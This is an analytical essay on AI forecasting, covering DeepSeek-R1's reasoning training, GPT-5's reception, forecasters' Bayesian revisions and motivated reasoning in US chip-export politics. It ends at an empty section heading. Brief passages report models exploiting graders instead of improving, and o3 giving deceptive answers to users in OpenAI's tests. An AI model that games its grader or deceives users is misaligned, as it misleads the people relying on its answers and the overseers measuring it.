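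### What public reasoning training meant for AGI dates

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he wrote that DeepSeek's releases did not change this. He had already assumed that costs would keep falling, so an on-trend model gave him no reason to move the date. His reasoning about cost is sound, but it doesn't account for the working recipe for reasoning training that DeepSeek also published.

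OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reasoning training worked, but kept the method secret. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how DeepSeek had trained its own reasoning model. The paper's most striking result was that an experimental model called R1-Zero learned to reason without any human-written examples of reasoning.

The training starts with V3's base model. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each one a reward for a correct result and another for laying out the answer in the required format. The training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

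advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all are in the right format. The correctness reward averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, without anyone having to judge the reasoning behind them.

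After 10,400 rounds of this, R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work. R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1. The added stages made R1 much better at following instructions but raised the competition score only to 79.8%.

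Amodei described R1 as essentially a replication of o1 and did not mention R1-Zero. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter asked whether he had played down R1-Zero on purpose, and quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who considered it significantly more important than R1. The team had a point, because R1-Zero showed people outside the leading companies that such a simple method worked and needed so little human help. Researchers at OpenAI, who had built o1 and already announced o3, probably learned much less from it.

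A simple public recipe could bring AGI closer by letting more companies work on the same problem, and it made progress less likely to depend on one company's secret. But DeepSeek's results also showed the method's limits. R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on one test of competitive programming and 38 on another, but by only seven on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, and three on a test of code editing. Guo and colleagues explained that they hadn't done much of this training on software because checking it takes too long. They also warned that for tasks such as writing, where a program can't verify the answer, a model may learn to exploit the grader instead of improving.

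METR found the same pattern in longer tasks. In March 2025, it estimated time horizons of 35 minutes for R1 and 33 minutes for V3. Its June estimates, from a different set of tasks, were 27 and 18 minutes, a gain of about half a doubling. Either way, R1's advantage was far smaller than its mathematics scores suggested.

An example with invented numbers shows how a large update about reasoning training can lead to a small one about AGI. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that rivals can easily copy reasoning training. They expect a good copy within four months with 50% probability if copying is easy and 10% if it is hard. R1 then has a Bayes factor of 5 and raises the 60% to 88%. If the forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 35% chance when copying is easy and 30% when it is hard, their overall forecast rises from 33% to 34.4%. Someone who thinks competition matters more to AGI timelines would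 update further, but even a five-point shift would require the two AGI forecasts to differ by about 18 points.

Reasoning models sped up progress on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 had already provided most of the evidence that they would. A forecaster who had taken those models into account should have shifted at most a percentage point or two of probability toward earlier AGI dates because of R1. One who had ignored them should have made a larger correction when R1 launched, but because of o1 and o3 rather than R1 itself.

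### Whether "China caught up" was wrong or premature

The claim was false in January 2025. METR later estimated a time horizon of 39 minutes for o1, which was fully released in December 2024, and 27 minutes for R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tested both on machine-learning problems and found that R1 did not catch up with the closed reasoning models. The updated R1 of May 2025 still trailed o1.

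If the claim was only premature, it would have come true later. The model most likely to have made it true is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models at designing web pages and similar work on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In Arena's general text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less.

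Other results were weaker. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. A week after the launch, British and American government testers tried K3 on computer security (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. It never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts at writing attack code, which the American models did about half the time. These tests cover only one field, so K3 may have been closer to the frontier elsewhere, but they rule out general parity.

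Headlines from the following months seem to conflict. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing the gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. The 3% and nine-month figures are compatible. For example, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro were three points apart on a mathematics exam where both scored near the maximum, but eight months apart overall.

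Nearly two years after R1, the "caught up" claim still looks wrong rather than premature. It might yet come true, but the measured gap has not steadily shrunk since January 2025. The gap may persist partly because following is easier than leading. Axios notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training their models on millions of exchanges with American ones. If the accusation is true, such training could keep a company within a few months of the leaders without ever putting it ahead. But DeepSeek's own engineering was original, so copying can't explain all of China's progress.

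The view that a fast Chinese follower was itself important news holds up much better. Amodei accepted it even while arguing that V3's cost was on trend. Many people had expected costs to fall again, but a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate such a fall, and he called this geopolitically significant. A government that had assumed a lead of several years was right to change its plans. The evidence in January 2025 suggested that Chinese developers were less than a year behind and likely to stay there, which fits every later measurement in the table.

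## GPT-5 as a worked case

After R1, many people overestimated how close China had come to the frontier of AI. People then expected GPT-5 to be another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and when it launched, many concluded that progress at the frontier had stopped. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, written within weeks of the launch, quotes *New Scientist* on slowing progress and the *Financial Times* on whether AI was hitting a wall.

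### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, called the model "a significant leap in intelligence" over all the company's previous models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document OpenAI published the same day, more modestly presents each model in the GPT-5 family as the successor to a recent one, with the fast model replacing GPT-4o, and GPT-5-Thinking replacing o3.

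The system card shows large gains in reliability and almost none in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall without web access, GPT-5-Thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and o3 answered 54%. But in typical ChatGPT conversations with web access, GPT-5-Thinking gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3 did. When OpenAI asked the models about images it had removed, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking 9%. Larger models usually remember more facts, so the flat recall score suggests that OpenAI did not build GPT-5 on a much larger model.

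Estimates of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, support the same conclusion. Each earlier whole-number GPT used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February.

In Epoch AI's explanation, training has two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training covers everything afterwards, including reasoning training. Companies once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, but reasoning methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million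 of post-training. These figures exclude experiments. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as its final training run shrank.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments while rivals were catching up. The forecaster Peter Wildeford writes in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* (2025) that OpenAI would not have had enough chips for a model ten times the scale of GPT-4.5 until the end of that year. GPT-5 therefore could not show what a much larger model would achieve.

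### A 25-fold gain and a small step

Epoch AI found that time horizons, as measured by METR, rose 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, after rising 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The smaller rise doesn't suggest a slowdown, because less time passed between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 releases.

| | Rise in time horizon | Months between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 34 | 6.6 months |
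| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 29 | 6.2 months |

The pace was slightly faster in the second period, but the difference is too small to mean much. METR later revised GPT-5's score up and the scores of two GPT-4 versions down, which makes the second rise even larger.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-5 with o3 and reached a less favorable result. The company, which tests AI models, combines eight benchmarks into one index. GPT-5 scored a record 68 at its highest reasoning setting but 67 at medium, close to o3's score. The company wrote that the improvement over o3 was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or from GPT-4o to o1. GPT-5 also wrote 64% more text than o3 to score 68, so some of the small gain came from using more compute on each question.

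Both results are correct because most of the improvement had already come by the time of o3. A 25-fold rise is 4.6 doublings, and the step from o3 to GPT-5 accounts for less than 0.6 of them, or about 12%. That step took 113 of the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 13%, so GPT-5 added roughly as much progress as one would expect for the time since o3.

Epoch AI's collection of test results shows how much the impression depends on the choice of test:

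| Test | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 | Best earlier model from any company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| SimpleBench (common sense) | 18% | 53% | 57% | 62% |
| VPCT (physics from pictures) | 40% | 52% | 66% | 58% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 0% | 10% | 25% | 19% |

On the science test, o3 had left little room for improvement. On FrontierMath, where every model still failed most problems, GPT-5 gained more over o3 than o3 had gained over GPT-4o. GPT-5 set a record on only two of the four tests, as the last column shows, which helps explain why people who followed every company were disappointed.

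Older benchmarks could not have shown a second leap. The *New Scientist* journalist told Obsolete that he had relied partly on HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second jump is much smaller in percentage points, but GPT-5 eliminated 80% of GPT-4's failures, while GPT-4 eliminated 67% of GPT-3's. On the harder SWE-bench Verified, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

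### The argument for a plateau

The best arguments for a plateau rested on a reason for progress to stop, not on a single score. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved broadly because of larger pretraining runs, but that further increases in scale later brought smaller gains. Companies then turned to post-training, which in his view improves a model at particular tasks without making it much more capable overall. He compared it to souping up a car instead of building a more powerful one.

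In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued that the underlying problem is that these models cannot generalise reliably beyond the kinds of examples in their training data. This would explain why GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and misjudged how the parts of an object fit together, and why several rich companies had all failed to build something clearly better. Marcus wanted researchers to give systems explicit models of the world and combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

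Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 suggests another reason to expect a slowdown. By one estimate, companies could increase compute for post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining would match it in eight months, and further increases would then substantially raise the total cost of training. Epoch AI judged that such growth could not last much more than a year.

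### Returns from pretraining

Newport was right that companies had shifted away from pretraining, and people who expected fast progress noticed it too. OpenAI had hoped for much more from GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

A rough test is to compare GPT-4.5 with Kimi K2, a Chinese model released five months later. Neither is a reasoning model. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on LessWrong, puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at 100 to 200 times the compute of K2's. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4.5 leads by 69% to 55% on GPQA Diamond and by 35% to 26% on SimpleBench, but K2 leads by 59% to 45% on Aider Polyglot, a programming test. K2 benefited from newer methods, so the comparison understates what the extra compute achieved.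 Even so, the gains are modest for 100 times the compute, which supports the claim that returns had weakened.

GPT-5 adds little to this evidence because OpenAI had not scaled up the model's training, and a small gain from a smaller training run can't show that larger runs have stopped working. Marcus wrote that GPT-5's disappointing performance should make it clear that pure scaling is not the path to AGI, but the most it can show is that OpenAI preferred to use its limited compute elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, took that choice as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from more pretraining, while Epoch AI attributed it largely to deadlines and scarce compute.

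### Narrow gains and the olympiad model

Scores had risen fastest in mathematics and programming because programs can check the answers, and this was good evidence for Newport's claim that post-training brings only narrow gains. But 19 days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI announced a result that was harder to explain this way. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the researchers' statements. An experimental reasoning model attempted the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad under contest conditions, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof. The model solved five problems and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

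Olympiad proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, so OpenAI could not simply reward the model for producing the right number. The researchers said they had used general methods, not ones designed for the olympiad. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team had started the project only a few months earlier. If so few people could make such progress so quickly, OpenAI probably still had ways to improve its models.

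OpenAI also said that this model was not GPT-5 and that it would not release anything as good at mathematics for several months, so anyone who read the announcement knew in August that GPT-5 was not the best OpenAI could do, at least in mathematics. The result left more doubt about other work. Greenblatt argued at the time that the methods might not help much with long programming tasks. A commenter replied that tasks with poor feedback were probably the main obstacle to very rapid progress, so any advance on them mattered. Greenblatt largely withdrew his argument, though he still expected no noticeable jump when the methods reached products.

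Some sceptics doubted that GPT-5 involved any new training. *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued*, an article published by the University of Edinburgh, speculated that GPT-5-Thinking might just query existing models repeatedly. This contradicts OpenAI's system card, which describes training the model by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. But the article was partly right about the role of extra computation. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-5 wrote 23 times as much text at its highest setting as at its lowest, and its score rose from 44 to 68.

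### The same old failures

Marcus gave many examples of GPT-5's mistakes, most of which people had found within hours of the launch. He noted that essentially the same thing had happened with every earlier model. The examples are poor evidence for a plateau, because users had found silly mistakes just as quickly when AI was improving fast. To detect a plateau, one would have to measure how often models fail and check whether that rate has stopped falling.

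OpenAI's error counts show that some failures became much rarer with GPT-5. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete, for example, o3 deceived the user 47% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking 17%. But OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, and the AI grader in its factuality test agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time. The improvement also varied by test, and on SimpleQA without web access the rate of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%. Still, these results are hard to explain unless the model had improved at avoiding mistakes.

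The near-tie among companies is also weak evidence of a shared barrier. Companies that use similar methods and chips will produce similar models at any given time, whether progress is fast or slow. A barrier would have to stop the whole group from improving, but the best FrontierMath score in Epoch AI's data rose from 9% in December 2024 to 25% with GPT-5.

METR's result was slight evidence against a plateau. If progress had stopped completely at o3, GPT-5's expected score would have been about 92 minutes, but it scored 137. With noise of 0.6 doublings, that score was about 1.6 times as likely under a seven-month doubling time as under a complete stop. This doesn't rule out a plateau, but someone who used this measure should have become a little less confident in one after the launch.

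### Greenblatt's revision

Greenblatt took GPT-5 as a reason to expect slower progress, and he explained his change of mind in numbers. He was forecasting AI that can fully automate AI research and development. This is a narrower milestone than AGI, but AI that reached it could speed up later progress.

| Full automation of AI research by the start of | January 2025 | August 2025 | Bayes factor against |
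|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% (odds of 1:3) | 15% (odds of 3:17) | 1.9 |
| 2033 | 50% (odds of 1:1) | 45% (odds of 9:11) | 1.2 |

The last column is the old odds divided by the new odds. These factors reflect eight months of evidence, including the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 as well as GPT-5. If the evidence against automation by 2029 had arrived evenly, each month's evidence would have divided the odds by about 1.08, enough to lower a 25% forecast to 23.5%.

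Greenblatt became less confident because very fast progress, a real possibility at the start of the year, had not appeared. Companies had spent little compute on reinforcement learning until then, so they might have increased it quickly and made large gains, especially in programming. Larger pretraining runs might also have started to work better. In late July he wrote *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?*, which explains how models from Anthropic and xAI had already weakened the case for very fast progress. He worried that he had not lowered his forecast enough and named GPT-5's release as a good time to reassess it.

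He also gave specific numbers before the launch. His median forecast for GPT-5's time horizon was 2.75 hours, slightly below the value implied by a four-month doubling trend from o3. A horizon of more than six hours would have meant progress was relatively fast, possibly very fast. A score below trend would have strengthened the case against fast progress, but he warned that such a score would be harder to recognise because METR's test can barely distinguish two hours from three.

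An ordinary result can matter to someone who took a leap seriously, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before the launch, a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a leap, meaning progress fast enough to take GPT-5 to six hours, and otherwise expects a four-month doubling time. With noise of 0.6 doublings, the measured 137 minutes is about 12.5 times less likely under the leap, so the 10% drops to just under 1%. If the chance of automated AI research by 2029 is 60% with a leap and 20% without one, the overall forecast falls from 24% to 20%. Unusually large errors are more common in practice than a bell curve implies, so the true factor may be lower than 12.5, but even a factor of 5 would bring the forecast down to 21%.

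Someone who had never expected a leap had almost no reason to revise their timeline. Wildeford had forecast a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. After the launch he kept his median date for AGI at 2033 because GPT-5 had confirmed the trend he was already using. He agreed with Greenblatt that the result was strong evidence against very rapid gains from reinforcement learning. If he had previously given such gains any weight, the probability he assigned to AGI in the next few years should have fallen slightly, even though his median stayed the same.

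Greenblatt extrapolated from METR's time horizons, which he expected to double about every 170 days. GPT-5's horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes, so reaching one working month would take 8.6 doublings, or about four years. That would be the summer of 2029, after his first deadline. He then expected around two more years to pass before AI could do all research engineering, and another three to 18 months before it could do the rest of AI research. His remaining 15% therefore depended mostly on progress being faster than his central forecast.

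The 2033 forecast fell less because some of the year's evidence favored raising it. Progress had stayed on or slightly above the long-run trend, which made it less likely that AI had reached the top of an S-shaped curve soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt thought the lack of a leap outweighed this evidence, but only enough to lower the forecast by five points.

### Whether he overreacted to one model

A reader asked Greenblatt why this was not over-updating on a single release. OpenAI might have aimed to match its rivals with the smallest possible model, undercut Anthropic on price or avoid alarming the public. In any of those cases, GPT-5 would be poor evidence of how fast AI could improve.

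Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained a relatively small model, which supports part of this objection, since a model built for maximum performance would have been stronger evidence about the limits of AI. But Greenblatt had drawn on several companies' releases, and wanting to sell a cheap product can't explain why none of them had produced the leap. His July post also shows he had doubts before the launch. The ten-point drop would have been too large a response to GPT-5 alone, but it is reasonable after eight months in which a possibility he had taken seriously did not come true.

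Newport and Marcus both gave reasons to expect slower progress, but neither gave a probability before and after GPT-5 in the pieces they published that August. Readers could not tell how much of the two writers' pessimism came from the launch and how much predated it.

### What later models showed

Newport had asked whether current AI was about as good as it would be for a while. Claude Opus 4.5 showed that it wasn't. It came out 109 days after GPT-5, and METR measured its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, just over twice GPT-5's. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents slop and said it would take a decade to make them work. Wiblin recounts that after trying the new agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

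The way this happened also counts against Marcus's explanation. Wiblin could find no progress on the abilities that models supposedly needed, such as learning after training or building a model of the world. As far as he could tell, companies had used more data, compute and reinforcement learning until models made few enough mistakes to finish long tasks. Later AI proofs of previously unsolved mathematical problems are even harder to attribute to memorised answers. Marcus could still reply that the proofs combine familiar techniques, but that is a much weaker limit than the one he described in 2025.

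The limit on post-training compute hasn't produced a visible slowdown either. Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in that compute to end within roughly a year of September 2025, but METR still estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. Epoch AI had also predicted that companies would return to larger training runs, which could sustain progress after the easy gains from post-training ran out.

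In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt changed his forecast again, raising the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That implies a Bayes factor of about 2.3. Opus 4.5 alone had not changed his forecast much, because some models will beat expectations by chance, but its successor beat them again. He had also seen AI complete programming projects that would take people months or years. He concluded that he had underestimated AI's time horizon on large, easily checked programming tasks that need few new ideas. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, and now thought it was about 20 times as long.

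Newport's claim that progress would be uneven has held up better than the rest of the plateau argument. Greenblatt found that AI still had poor judgement in many fields and was improving at it much more slowly than at completing tasks on its own. He suspected that judgement depends mostly on pretraining, which he thought was progressing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Marcus had defined hitting a wall as real progress on some dimensions and none on others. Slow progress in judgement comes close to that definition, but judgement is still improving, and a model can become far more useful even if its judgement improves slowly.

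## Checking whether an update was motivated

In August 2025, Newport and Marcus were defending a view of the technology. People in Washington also had policies to defend, which gave them reasons to prefer one reading of a launch over another. An official who wants light regulation can use the news that AI has reached a plateau, and one who wants tighter chip controls can use the news that China is catching up. Motivated updating means changing a belief, or the weight one gives to evidence, according to which conclusion is convenient. Nobody can observe it directly, but a public record often helps to answer four questions:

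- Did the person already hold the conclusion before the launch?
- Had they said what result would change their mind?
- Do they give equal weight to results that point the other way?
- Did they revise their view when later evidence reversed?

It is reasonable to judge a launch against an existing view, as Wildeford did when he kept his median date for AGI because GPT-5 roughly matched his forecast. But someone who reached a conclusion months before a launch can't honestly give the launch as the reason for it. An update is harder to fake when forecasters say in advance how they would interpret a result. Greenblatt wrote before GPT-5 that a time horizon above six hours would mean relatively fast progress, so he could not easily reinterpret the model's actual time horizon of 137 minutes afterwards.

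The requirement of equal weight follows from Bayes' rule. If a strong Chinese model would raise someone's confidence in export controls, a weak one has to lower it, so someone who would claim that either result supports the controls is not treating the result as evidence.

Checking whether someone revises their view when the evidence changes takes the longest. A person who made an honest mistake should revise it, but someone who needed the conclusion is more likely to find a new argument for it.

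### First statements on R1

On 27 January 2025, as technology shares fell, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a wake-up call for American industry. The Hill reported that he also said it could be positive, because companies might reach the same result without spending billions.

*DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, collects reactions from Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said DeepSeek made it "all but official" that China was catching up. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accused China of stealing intellectual property and called its progress a serious threat. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI task force, said companies needed clarity as soon as possible.

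Schumer's wording was more accurate than the popular claim that China had already caught up, since R1 was still behind the best American models, though by less than a year. None of the politicians Mintz quotes gave a date for AGI. Despite the alarm in their speeches, Mintz saw no sign that Congress planned to speed up AI legislation.

The White House used R1 to criticise the previous administration in two incompatible ways. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that R1 proved Trump right to rescind President Biden's order on AI safety, which he thought had held American companies back. Sacks argued that China imposed no similar restrictions, but *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, complained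 that the Biden administration had done nothing while China advanced. Yet only 15 days earlier, that administration had issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes the rule as one of the administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policymaking.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can't have been his reason. R1 was also poor evidence that he was right to rescind it. American companies had stayed ahead during the 15 months the order was in force, and a Chinese model that still trailed them does not show that the order slowed them down.

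### Opposite lessons about export controls

R1 also set off an argument about American controls on chip exports. Several of the people who drew lessons from it had taken the same side earlier that month or long before:

- On 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, called for strong export controls. Matt Pottinger was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.
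- On 23 January, four days before the market panic, John Villasenor opposed Biden's new chip rule in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025).
- On 30 January, the two leaders of a House committee on China wrote that DeepSeek demonstrated "what the Select Committee has long argued". Their letter appears in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

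Villasenor's argument about R1 appeared on 29 January in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). A few days later, Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, senators from opposite parties, joined the debate with a letter described in The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025).

| | What R1 showed about the controls | What to do |
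|---|---|---|
| Amodei | They were working, and loopholes were closing | Tighten them |
| House committee leaders | Officials had updated them too slowly | Tighten them |
| Warren and Hawley | They had failed because of corporate lobbying | Tighten them |
| Villasenor | They might be speeding China up, because scarcity forces engineers to innovate | Rely on investment and light regulation instead |

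The first three rows contain the same policy recommendation but different views on whether the controls had worked. Warren and Hawley agreed with Villasenor that R1 showed the controls had failed, but drew the opposite conclusion about policy. The recommendations therefore depended much less on R1 than one would think from the arguments.

This still doesn't prove bad faith, because a policy's value depends on the stakes as well as on whether it works. In an example with invented numbers, a supporter gives controls a 70% chance of working and an opponent gives them 30%. Both think success would be worth 100 points. After R1's release, both conclude that China is a more capable rival than they had thought, which raises the value of success to 130 points. They also conclude that the controls are less likely to work, updating by a Bayes factor of 0.64.

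| | Chance that controls work | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter before R1 | 70% | 70 |
| Supporter after R1 | 60% | 78 |
| Opponent before R1 | 30% | 30 |
| Opponent after R1 | 22% | 28 |

Both have treated the evidence the same way and moved further apart on policy. But the supporter has also admitted that R1 is evidence against the controls' effectiveness. Amodei and the committee leaders did not admit this, but Gregory Allen did in testimony to Congress. He saw some merit in the argument that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI companies, but rejected the claim that advanced AI no longer needs huge numbers of chips.

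R1 came too early to be strong evidence about whether the controls work. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect. If so, a good Chinese model in January 2025 was nearly as likely with effective controls as with useless ones.

Some recommendations made sense however one interpreted R1. Mintz (2025) reports that in April the House committee urged the government to prepare for surprises from advanced AI and to monitor China's progress towards it. Both could be useful whether China was two months or two years behind.

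### Sacks and Krishnan on GPT-5

Sacks wrote in a post on 9 August 2025, two days after GPT-5 came out, that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning the predictions of people who fear an AI catastrophe. He thought these predictions depended on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post in full.

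Sacks saw the opposite happening. Leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different strengths. He welcomed the competition among five American companies, partly because he feared that one dominant company could join with the state to censor and control people. He also thought models still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He acknowledged strong progress and wrote that the situation could change.

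The post doesn't mention GPT-5 or give a date for AGI. Sacks called AGI overhyped in a sentence about job losses, but his main argument was about take-off and dominance by one company. On Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post and said he was quite pleased with GPT-5, so a person could accept the argument without thinking the launch had failed.

Sacks was right that no company had pulled away. If a rapid take-off had already begun, companies could not have kept overtaking one another. But many people who expected a take-off thought it would begin only once AI could automate AI research, which *AI 2027* placed two years later. Until then, they too would expect a close race. Suppose the chance of seeing closely matched models in 2025 was 80% if a take-off was coming later and 90% if it was not. The Bayes factor is then 0.89, which lowers a 30% belief in a later take-off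 to about 28%.

The four questions can be applied to Sacks, whose support for light regulation predated GPT-5. He found support for that position in an unexpectedly strong Chinese model in January and in closely matched American models in August. He partly answered what would change his mind by warning that the market might shrink to a few companies, but he set no date or threshold. He acknowledged some progress but didn't mention OpenAI's olympiad result from July, which suggested that companies had stronger models than the public ones he was comparing.

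A person's interests are also relevant, but they don't settle whether an update was motivated. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that Sacks's investment firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House. That reduced one conflict of interest, but a venture capitalist may favour light regulation without owning shares in any particular company.

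Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further in the weeks after the launch, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Whether this was reasonable depends on what "imminent" meant. GPT-5 was decent evidence against AGI within six months, because it gave some idea of what OpenAI had ready. It could not disprove AGI within five years, since a single score could barely distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one. In the post, Krishnan gave no date, so nobody can score the claim, and he did not say what result would have proved the notion right.

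Krishnan's claim was much stronger than Sacks's, and critics should not treat the two as one position. Sacks could accept AGI in 2029 and still be right that several companies would reach it together. Krishnan's claim rules out AGI in 2029 if "imminent" covers the next few years.

### Whether the policies came first

Within days, Mowshowitz heard the claim that AI progress had plateaued spreading through Washington. He quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, as saying that many people who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said that, with AGI no longer considered a risk, Washington had switched its focus to making American chips and models dominant.

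Mowshowitz replied that the government had chosen this course long before GPT-5, which merely supplied a talking point. The dates mostly support him.

| Date in 2025 | Decision or launch |
|---|---|
| 13 January | The Biden administration issues its AI diffusion rule on chip exports |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, and Trump orders a review of export controls |
| 23 January | Trump orders officials to write an AI Action Plan within six months |
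| 15 April | Nvidia discloses new limits on selling its H20 chip to China |
| May | The Trump administration drops the diffusion rule and announces a deal on AI chips with the United Arab Emirates |
| 14 July | Nvidia says the administration will let it sell the H20 to China again |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 8 December | Trump says Nvidia may sell its stronger H200 chip to approved customers in China |

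Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that by 8 May the administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule. That was three months before GPT-5 launched, and the Action Plan came out 15 days before the launch. Even the December decision fits Mowshowitz's account, because the administration went on loosening the controls two weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 had undermined the talk of a plateau.

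Dates can rule out GPT-5 as the cause of earlier decisions, but they can't show that it had no effect. A disappointing launch might have weakened opposition to a policy or discouraged officials from reconsidering it. Measuring that effect would require knowing what the administration would have done if GPT-5 had been impressive. Kasten's account suggests that the launch changed conversations, and the *Financial Times* analysts may have mistaken a change in how people justified the policy for a change in the policy itself.

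R1 more plausibly influenced a decision. By the end of January, Bloomberg had reported that the administration was considering tighter controls on the H20 (FGS Global, 2025), and the House committee leaders had cited DeepSeek in asking for such controls. The restriction followed in April. R1 may have hastened it, but supporters had wanted tighter controls before R1, and Trump had ordered his review on the day R1 was released. The reversal in July shows that a reaction to one launch may be short-lived when other interests oppose it.

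### What the same officials said in 2026

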